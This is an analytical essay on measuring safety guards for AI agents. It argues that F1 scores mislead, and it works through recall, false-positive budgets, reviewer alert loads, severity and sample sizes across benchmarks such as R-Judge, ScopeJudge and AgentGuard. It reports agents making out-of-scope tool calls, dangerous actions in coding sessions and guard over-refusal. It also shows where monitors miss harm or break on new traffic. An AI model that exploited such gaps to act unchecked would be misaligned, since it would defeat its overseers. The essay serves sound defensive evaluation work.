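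The fairer rule for comparison depends on whether the user has labelled runs. A developer with none will probably use the released rule and get roughly the first score. A developer with a few hundred can adjust the threshold, and would learn little from a table that reported only scores at the default thresholds.

### Gaps that could be chance

The TACIT guard by Jiao and Anderson scores 97.0 on R-Judge, and AgentDoG-4B scores 92.7. Their test split has only 116 runs, so each run is worth nearly a point and the gap is about five runs.

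The uncertainty in the score is estimated with a bootstrap. A program draws 116 runs at random from the 116 test runs, allowing repeats, and calculates the score on that sample. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the scores form the confidence interval. For TACIT's best version on R-Judge, the interval's half-width is 3.5 points. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,400 runs, more than twice as many as R-Judge contains.

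Comparing two such intervals is a crude way to compare two guards that judged the same runs. Some runs are hard for every guard, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores. A paired test removes that shared variation by using only the runs that one guard got right and the other got wrong. If the guards are equally good, each of these runs is equally likely to favor either one.

Suppose one guard makes three mistakes on the 116 runs and another makes eight, which is close to the published scores. If the second guard's mistakes include the first guard's three, the guards disagree on five runs and the first guard is right on all five. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided 6 percent of the time. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on eleven runs and the first guard is right on eight, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided 23 percent of the time.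 If the second guard made one more mistake in the first case, the 6 percent would fall to 3 percent, and many researchers would then call the difference significant.

Pairing can also confirm small differences. When Jiao and Anderson added TACIT's readout to a Llama-3.1-8B guard they had already trained, the average score rose from 85.8 to 87.0. That 1.2-point gain is smaller than the 1.5-point half-width of the higher score's interval. But when they calculated the gain on each of the 2,000 samples, scoring both systems on the same runs, the interval for the gain was entirely above zero.

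AgentDoG's lead over GPT-5.2 on R-Judge is less secure. AgentDoG made 46 mistakes on 564 runs, and GPT-5.2 made 52. A paired test would find that difference significant at the usual 5 percent level only if GPT-5.2 had made all 46 of the mistakes AgentDoG made (calculated). Gemini 3 Flash made 27 mistakes, and its lead over AgentDoG would be significant even if the two had no mistakes in common.

A score from a large test set can still be uncertain if many of the prompts are versions of each other. SingGuard's set from public benchmarks has 3,435 prompts, but they are versions of 562 originals, about six of each. If a guard misjudges a prompt in English, it will probably misjudge the Thai version too. A confidence interval that treated all 3,435 as independent could be up to 2.5 times too narrow.

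### Whether the order holds on other test sets

In the main table of *AgentDoG*, a different model leads on each of the three test sets. Gemini 3 Flash leads on R-Judge. An 8-billion-parameter AgentDoG guard leads on ASSE-Safety with 83.4, ahead of the older guard ShieldAgent at 82.9 and AgentDoG-4B at 81.2. AgentDoG-4B leads only on ATBench. The abstract claims state-of-the-art performance "in diverse and complex interactive scenarios", but no single model in the table achieves that.

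Jiao and Anderson tested AgentDoG-4B on six benchmarks, including three that its developers hadn't reported on. Their own guard, TACIT, is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. In the main test, they trained TACIT on 80 percent of every benchmark and tested it on the rest. In the second, they left one benchmark at a time out of the training data and tested TACIT on all of that benchmark. The scores are macro-F1, and the TACIT columns show its most accurate version on Qwen3-4B.

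| Benchmark | AgentDoG-4B, test split | TACIT, test split | AgentDoG-4B, all runs | TACIT, benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 92.7 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| ASSEBench | 81.4 | 89.8 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| ATBench | 63.3 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 58.7 |
| TraceSafe | 44.7 | 86.5 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 43.3 | 72.7 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 48.2 | 76.9 | 41.5 | 56.2 |
| Mean | 62.3 | 86.2 | 61.1 | 65.7 |

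Jiao and Anderson measured a macro-F1 of 91.7 for AgentDoG on all the R-Judge runs, which matches the score calculated from the error counts in AgentDoG's own paper. On TraceSafe, OpenAgentSafety and AgentDojo, AgentDoG scores below 50, the macro-F1 expected from flagging cases at random as often as harmful cases occur. A developer who chose AgentDoG for its R-Judge score might therefore get a very good guard or an almost useless one, depending on how closely the agent's runs resembled that benchmark. Part of the gap in scores comes from the benchmarks' different definitions of harm, as the TraceSafe example shows.

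TACIT's average score falls from 86.2 to 65.7 when it has no training data from the benchmark it is tested on, and its lead over AgentDoG shrinks from 24 points to less than five. The two TACIT averages come from different sets of runs, but that explains little of the drop, since AgentDoG's average differs by only 1.2 points between the sets. On ATBench, TACIT drops by 36 points and ends up slightly behind AgentDoG. A simpler version of TACIT, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averages 58.3 without training data from the test benchmark, which is also below AgentDoG's average.

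A developer who can label several hundred runs from their own agent and train TACIT's classifier on them might hope for something like its 86.2 average. One who wants to download a guard and use it without training should expect something closer to TACIT's other average, 65.7, with a wide spread, since the individual benchmark scores run from 48 to 89. The interval around that average is only ±1.0 point, but it covers only the choice of runs within the six benchmarks. It therefore understates the uncertainty for a new deployment, which is more like a seventh benchmark than another sample from the first six.

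### Which claim an F1 score can support

Authors can claim the highest F1 on one named test set if they state its version, run every guard on the same cases, explain how they chose the thresholds and test whether the lead could be due to chance. The supportable claim for AgentDoG-4B is that it had the highest F1 of 20 models on the 500-run version of ATBench. That is an achievement for a model of its size, though the authors built the test with the same process they used for its training data.

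F1 alone can't support a claim about a fixed performance target. On a balanced set, a guard with an F1 of 0.90 could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 22 percent, and at SingGuard's harm rate of 67 percent the upper limit rises to 46 percent (calculated). It would be better to set the target on recall and the false-positive rate.

Even if all five premises hold, F1 alone can't show that a guard is the best one to use, because it ignores speed and may not weigh the errors as the developer would. On prompts from public benchmarks, the largest SingGuard model has an F1 of 91.29 when it writes out its reasoning and 91.23 when it only classifies. The SingGuard models take between 3.6 and 7.2 seconds per case to reason and about 50 milliseconds to classify. Few developers would make an agent wait several seconds before every action to gain 0.06 points of F1.

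## How to set targets for a guard

To set a target for a guard, a developer should first estimate how much damage a missed harmful action or a false block would do in the deployment, and how many alerts people can handle. There are then two methods, neither of which uses F1. One calculates a threshold from the two damage estimates. The other fixes the false-positive rate at a level users or reviewers can tolerate, then looks for the highest recall at that rate.

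### From costs to a threshold

Tuning a guard for F1 implies a ratio between the cost of a miss (c_FN) and the cost of a false block (c_FP). Here the developer states both costs, and the same break-even rule tells the guard to flag an action when its probability of harm, p, is high enough:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan (2001) derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a false block wastes one minute and a miss wastes a 2,400-minute working week, the guard should flag any action with more than a 0.04 percent chance of harm.

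The rule needs calibrated probabilities and representative data, according to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The documentation's lending example makes a miss five times as costly as a false alarm and gives the threshold as 1/5, which is the ratio of the costs, but the formula gives 1/6. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when an assistant should offer help, and the model that ranked cases best was the worst calibrated.

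The best decision also depends on the harm rate. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the harm rate (π), the cost of a miss (c_FN) and the cost of a false block (c_FP) affect it only through the ratio π × c_FN / ((1 − π) × c_FP). When harm is rare, halving the cost of a miss therefore has about the same effect as halving the harm rate. A guard calibrated on a balanced test set gives probabilities that are right only when half the actions are harmful, so the developer has to convert the threshold to the deployment's harm rate. The thresholds below are calculated for a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false block.

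| Harm rate in deployment | Threshold on a score calibrated at 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.09 |

A developer who knows the harm rate only to within a factor of 100 can't use this method to choose between 0.09 and 0.91, even if they know the costs exactly.

### A false-positive budget

The second method avoids that problem. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) describes it as choosing the threshold with the highest recall among those whose false-positive rate is at most a budget α. A developer can check whether a threshold meets the budget using benign traffic alone, whatever the harm rate.

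Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use this method for about 6,200 agent runs in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They reject F1 because it changes with the share of harmful runs, and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10 percent. They argue that review capacity sets α in practice.

A false-positive budget has to cover the guard's whole decision, with all its detectors or rules combined. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud-detection benchmark for agents that spend money, warns that seven detectors with a budget of 10 percent each produce a combined review rate of 47 percent. If their errors were independent, each detector would need a rate of about 1.5 percent to keep the total at 10 percent (calculated). *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) counts a clean action as one false positive, however many of the 23 rules fire on it.

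Whether to set a false-positive target per call or per episode depends on what a flag does. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) recommends a per-call target if a flag sends that call to review, and a per-episode target if a flag halts the agent. In its tests, a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent per call led to at least one flag in 59 percent of episodes.

A developer who sets a false-positive budget also needs a minimum recall, because a guard can meet a budget of 0.1 percent while catching only a fifth of the harm. Some guards can't meet a given budget at any useful threshold. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues built gave its highest possible score to about a quarter of benign runs, so it couldn't flag anything without flagging those too.

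The budget method is better when people read the alerts and nobody knows the harm rate. The cost method is better when the response to an alarm is automatic and uses few resources, such as a retry, and the developer has measured the harm rate. A developer can also use the cost method to choose between two operating points that both seem to fit the budget.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as guards on 4,897 tool calls by agents doing authorised hacking. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, and 7.7 percent of the calls went outside the permitted scope. *ScopeJudge* recommends the last two configurations below instead of the one with the highest F1. The false alarms are calculated from the published rates.

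| Guard and what it reads | F1 | Recall | False alarms per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, full transcript | 0.66 | 86% | 59 |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | 0.64 | 87% | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | 0.55 | 94% | 115 |

The configuration in the third row catches about five more violations per 1,000 calls than the one in the second row, and raises about 49 more false alarms. It is therefore worth using if one miss does more harm than about nine false alarms, which seems likely when a single call to the wrong server can breach a client's contract. Yet it has the lowest F1 of the three configurations.

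The second configuration flags 13.3 percent of calls, and the runs average 49 calls, so a reviewer would get six or seven alerts per run. Caldwell and colleagues nevertheless say it keeps recall high "without flooding reviewers". The alert rate might be lower in ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to tempt agents out of scope.

### Severity, undo and a second review

A single threshold treats every miss as equally bad. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 (such as an overwritten scratch file) to 10 (such as a leak of the company's entire source code). Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The costs in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

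| Possible harm | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten scratch file | 2 | 33% |
| Deleted production rows | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Leaked source code | 100,000 | 0.001% |

No developer is likely to have enough data to calibrate a guard at 0.001 percent. For the last class, it makes more sense to require approval every time or to deny the agent access. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, also separates rules by class. It accepts more false positives on hard limits and sets the operating point for rules that escalate to a person according to operators' capacity.

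If reviewers can check only a fixed number of alerts, they should see the actions with the highest expected loss, p × c_FN, where p is the probability that the action is harmful and c_FN is the loss from missing it. Ranking by p alone can put minor risks ahead of serious ones. Suppose that missing a deletion of production rows is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, and missing an overwrite of a scratch file is as bad as 2. A 2 percent chance of the deletion then has an expected loss of 20 false blocks, while a 90 percent chance of the overwrite has an expected loss of 1.8.

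A developer can also make a miss less harmful. If the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, anyone who notices a wrong deletion in that time can restore the branch in a few minutes. The guard can then use a much higher threshold for deletions. This doesn't work for sent emails or leaked keys.

A second review stage allows a looser first stage. The false-positive rates multiply, with the second measured on benign cases that the first has flagged:

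overall false-positive rate = first-stage rate × second-stage rate

When a guard has two stages and the second checks only what the first flags, their false-positive rates multiply. A filter that flags 2 percent of benign actions, followed by a check that confirms 5 percent of those flags, has an overall false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Recall multiplies too, so if the first stage catches 95 percent of dangerous actions and the second confirms 90 percent of those, the guard catches 85.5 percent. Auto mode's two stages follow this pattern. If the last stage is a person, that person's misses also lower recall, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

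### 100,000 actions and 100 alerts

Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 checked actions a day, and its reviewers can read 100 alerts. The harm rate is somewhere between 0.01 and 1 percent. The number of alerts is:

alerts = 100,000 × (πR + (1 − π)f)

If every alert were false, the reviewers could handle a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. True alerts use up some of that capacity, so the permitted rate is:

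f = (0.001 − πR) / (1 − π)

If the guard has a recall of 80 percent, the permitted false-positive rate is 0.092 percent at the lowest harm rate and 0.020 percent at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. At a harm rate of 1 percent, no false-positive rate is low enough, because the guard would raise 800 correct alerts a day, which already exceeds the daily alert limit.

The organisation has to choose a threshold before it knows the harm rate. Suppose it picks one with a false-positive rate of 0.09 percent.

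| | Harm rate 0.01% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a day | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Alerts a day | 98 | 170 | 889 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| Harmful actions the guard misses | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful actions that run if reviewers read only 100 alerts | 2 | 53 | 910 |

The last row assumes that reviewers pick alerts at random, recognise every harmful action they read, and let unread actions go ahead. If unread actions wait instead, the misses stay at 2, 20 and 200, but at the highest harm rate nearly 800 more actions are on hold at the end of each day.

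Pramod and colleagues say that a budget for benign traffic and a budget for all alerts are nearly the same when misuse is rare. This is roughly true at a misuse rate of 0.01 percent, since 90 of the 98 alerts are false, but it is badly wrong at 1 percent.

The stricter false-positive rate of 0.020 percent would keep the reviewers from being overloaded at a harm rate of 0.1 percent, but the guard would probably lose recall, and most of the review capacity would go unused if harm were rarer. It seems better to start at 0.09 percent and have the reviewers check 100 random alerts. They would find about 8, 47 or 90 of them correct, depending on the harm rate, which is enough to tell the three rates apart. If 90 are correct, a new threshold won't solve the problem, and the organisation should restrict what its agents can do.

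At the lowest rate, precision is 8 percent. If each alert takes five minutes to read, the organisation needs about an hour of review for each harmful action it stops. That is a small amount of time if the actions include deleted databases, but a lot if most are misnamed files.

The same guard would have an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced test set. The other guards in this table show that such a score indicates little about the reviewers' workload. All the F1 scores are calculated, and the false alerts are per 100,000 benign actions.

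| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on a balanced set | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard above | 80% | 0.09% | 0.888 | 90 |
| Ten times the false positives | 80% | 0.9% | 0.884 | 900 |
| Auto mode's published rates | 83% | 0.4% | 0.905 | 400 |
| Higher recall, many false positives | 95% | 5% | 0.950 | 5,000 |
| Lower recall, same budget | 50% | 0.09% | 0.666 | 90 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 100,000 |

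The guard with the highest F1 would raise 5,000 false alerts a day for reviewers who can read 100. A guard that catches half the harmful actions within that limit has the same F1, to two decimal places, as one that flags every action. At its published rates, auto mode would produce four times as many alerts as the reviewers can read, although it sends most blocked actions back to the agent instead of to a person.

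### How much data proves a target

A guard with a true false-positive rate of f has a (1 − f)^n chance of raising no false alarms in n independent benign cases. If it raises none, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is the value of f at which that chance is 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A developer needs about 3,000 benign cases with no false positives to show that a guard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. Each false positive in the sample raises the number of cases needed.

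| False positives in the sample | Benign cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A guard is likely to pass the 3,000-case test only if it is much better than the target. One with a true rate of 0.09 percent would pass only about 7 percent of the time. If the test used 17,000 cases and allowed up to ten false positives, a guard with a true rate of 0.05 percent would pass about three times in four.

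Gao uses the same calculation to decide whether a threshold can be certified. Certifying a false-positive rate of 5 percent takes 59 independent benign units, and 10 percent takes 29. One of his datasets had only 23, so he reported no threshold for it instead of claiming a false-positive rate of zero. Many tests are this small. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) measures false positives on 50 cases per benchmark, so even a result with no false positives would show only that the rate is below 5.8 percent (calculated).

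The organisation in the example sees 17,000 benign actions in a few hours. It can run the guard with blocking turned off and have reviewers label only the flagged actions. The rest can be counted as benign, because at most 1 percent of all actions are harmful, which is too few to change the benign total much. The sample should cover many users and days, since 5,000 near-identical actions from one script are closer to one case than to 5,000.

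The 3/n bound accounts for chance, but not for a change in the traffic. Xiao's threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, which put the upper bound on its false-positive rate at 1.5 percent, but it then flagged far more on new templates. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, thresholds meant to produce 10 percent false alarms gave 18.7 to 20.0 percent. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts agents' failures, had the opposite problem. At a nominal 10 percent budget, it never raised an alert in 25 of its 48 test configurations and repeats.

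The false-positive rate can also vary with the subject matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on guards for chatbots, reports rates of 1.5 percent on one set of chemistry questions and 26 percent on a harder set. A guard also needs a new threshold when its model changes. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, the threshold for a 2 percent false-alarm limit varied more than threefold between models, and one model's F1 score fell 28 points with another model's threshold.

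Recall follows the same arithmetic. With no misses in m harmful cases, the 95 percent lower bound is about 1 − 3/m.

| Recall to show | Harmful cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Harmful actions are much harder to find. At a harm rate of 0.01 percent, a random sample would need about 590,000 labelled actions to include 59 harmful ones. Ordinary operation won't reveal the ones the guard misses if reviewers read only alerts. Even if the guard had caught all 52 of Anthropic's real dangerous actions, that would have shown only that its recall was at least 94 percent.

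Developers therefore have to combine past incidents, staged attacks and altered benign runs, and report results for each separately, because staged cases may be easier. *ScopeJudge* collected about 380 violations by giving agents tempting tasks. It reports 87 percent recall for GLM-5.2, with a 95 percent interval of 83 to 90 percent if the calls are independent (calculated). The calls come from 100 runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

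### Targets and rates in published work

Few papers state a target, and fewer derive one from a deployment. Zheng, Liao and colleagues set the most demanding target in *WebGuard*, a dataset of 4,939 actions on 193 websites. They call 95 percent recall an "intolerable failure rate" for financial or legal actions, because the guard would miss one risky action in 20, and they ask for recall close to 100 percent. Their best model caught between 67 and 90 percent of high-risk actions, depending on the test, and did worst on kinds of website it hadn't trained on.

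*WebGuard* classes actions such as sending an email or deleting an account as "high-risk" even if the user asked for them, so the label doesn't mean the action is harmful. The guard responds by prompting the user to confirm. If one high-risk action in 100 is a mistake, a guard with 95 percent recall lets through one mistake per 2,000 high-risk actions (calculated). Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of these actions the agent takes and how much harm each mistake does.

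The target also has no limit on false alarms, so a guard could reach it by asking about every action. The dataset is too small for a strict test because it has only 1,108 high-risk actions. Even a guard that caught them all couldn't show that its true recall was at least 99.9 percent.

The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* had few false alarms but a low recovery rate. It checks each proposed tool call and can pass it, return feedback to the agent or block it. With the guard, 30 of 151 scenarios that had failed now succeeded (19.9 percent), and 2 of 429 that had succeeded now failed (0.5 percent). The 95 percent Wilson intervals, calculated from these counts, are 14 to 27 percent and 0.1 to 1.7 percent.

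The 0.5 percent includes only scenarios whose final outcome got worse. A wrong objection isn't counted if the agent still finished the task, so the rate of wrong objections could be much higher, and someone planning a review team couldn't use the 0.5 percent directly. Agents also vary from run to run, so some of the 30 rescued scenarios might have succeeded on a second attempt without a guard.

*AgentGuard* (2026) reports a much more intrusive guard for Claude Code. Across 300 runs, it cut abnormal executions from 69.0 to 26.7 percent, with an over-refusal rate of 19.3 percent. It prevented about two abnormal runs for each over-refusal, while the guard in *GuardianAgentBench* rescued 15 scenarios for each one it broke (both ratios are calculated). But AgentGuard eliminated three-fifths of the failures in its test, compared with only a fifth for the other guard. The two tests measure different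 failures, so the comparison can't show which guard is better, but a developer facing expensive failures might reasonably accept more over-refusals to prevent a larger share of them.

*AgentForesight* (2026), a paper on predicting failures in multi-agent systems, defines a "deployable region" for models. To fall inside it, a model must raise false alarms on at most 20 percent of safe runs and identify the correct step in at least half of unsafe runs. Only the paper's own model meets both targets, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent and the correct step identified in 59.5 percent of unsafe runs. The paper places DeepSeek-V4-Pro "just outside" the region, although its false-alarm rate of 43.2 percent is more than twice the limit.

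Other papers report recall at fixed limits. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses false-positive ceilings of 1, 5 and 10 percent, and its best detector catches 99.3 percent of malicious sessions at the 5 percent ceiling. These thresholds were chosen on the test sessions themselves. In AI control, the study of how to use untrusted models safely, Pramod and colleagues cite an audit budget of 2 percent of runs.

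| Work | Stated target or limit | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| *WebGuard* | Recall near 100% on high-risk actions | 67 to 90% |
| *AgentForesight* | False alarms on at most 20% of safe runs, correct step in at least 50% of unsafe runs | 2.4% and 59.5% |
| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | False-positive rate of 1, 5 or 10% | 99.3% recall at the 5% limit |
| Gao, on AgentDojo | False alarms on 10% of cases | 18.7 to 20.0% |
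| *GuardianAgentBench* | None | 0.5% of successes broken, 19.9% of failures recovered |
| *AgentGuard* | None | 19.3% over-refusal, abnormal runs down by 61% |

Limits of 5, 10 and 20 percent make results easy to compare, but they are loose for a busy deployment. If the 100,000 actions in the example came from 2,000 runs of 50 steps, a limit of 10 percent per run would allow about 200 false alerts a day, twice what the reviewers can read.

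### What a report should contain

Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor should fix eight things, including the unit that an alarm interrupts, the data behind the threshold and the cost of an intervention. For an action guard, a report should contain at least these:

- **Recall and false-positive rate, with counts.** Readers can then calculate precision, F1 and confidence intervals for themselves.
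- **The unit of a case.** A rate per action can become a far higher rate per run.
- **The threshold and the data used to choose it.** A threshold chosen on the test cases makes the results look better than they will be in use.
- **The source of the benign cases.** Ordinary traffic and benign look-alikes can give very different false-positive rates.
- **The source of the harmful cases and their labels.** Staged attacks may be easier to catch than real accidents, and label errors limit any score.
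- **Precision and daily alerts over a range of harm rates.** Developers rarely know the true rate, and reviewers' workload depends on it.
- **Recall for each severity class.** A good average can hide misses on the few actions that nobody can undo.
- **What happens after an alarm, and how many tasks the agent still completes.** A retry and a halted run have very different costs.
- **The versions of the guard, the agent and the test set.** A change to any of them can make an old threshold or comparison wrong.
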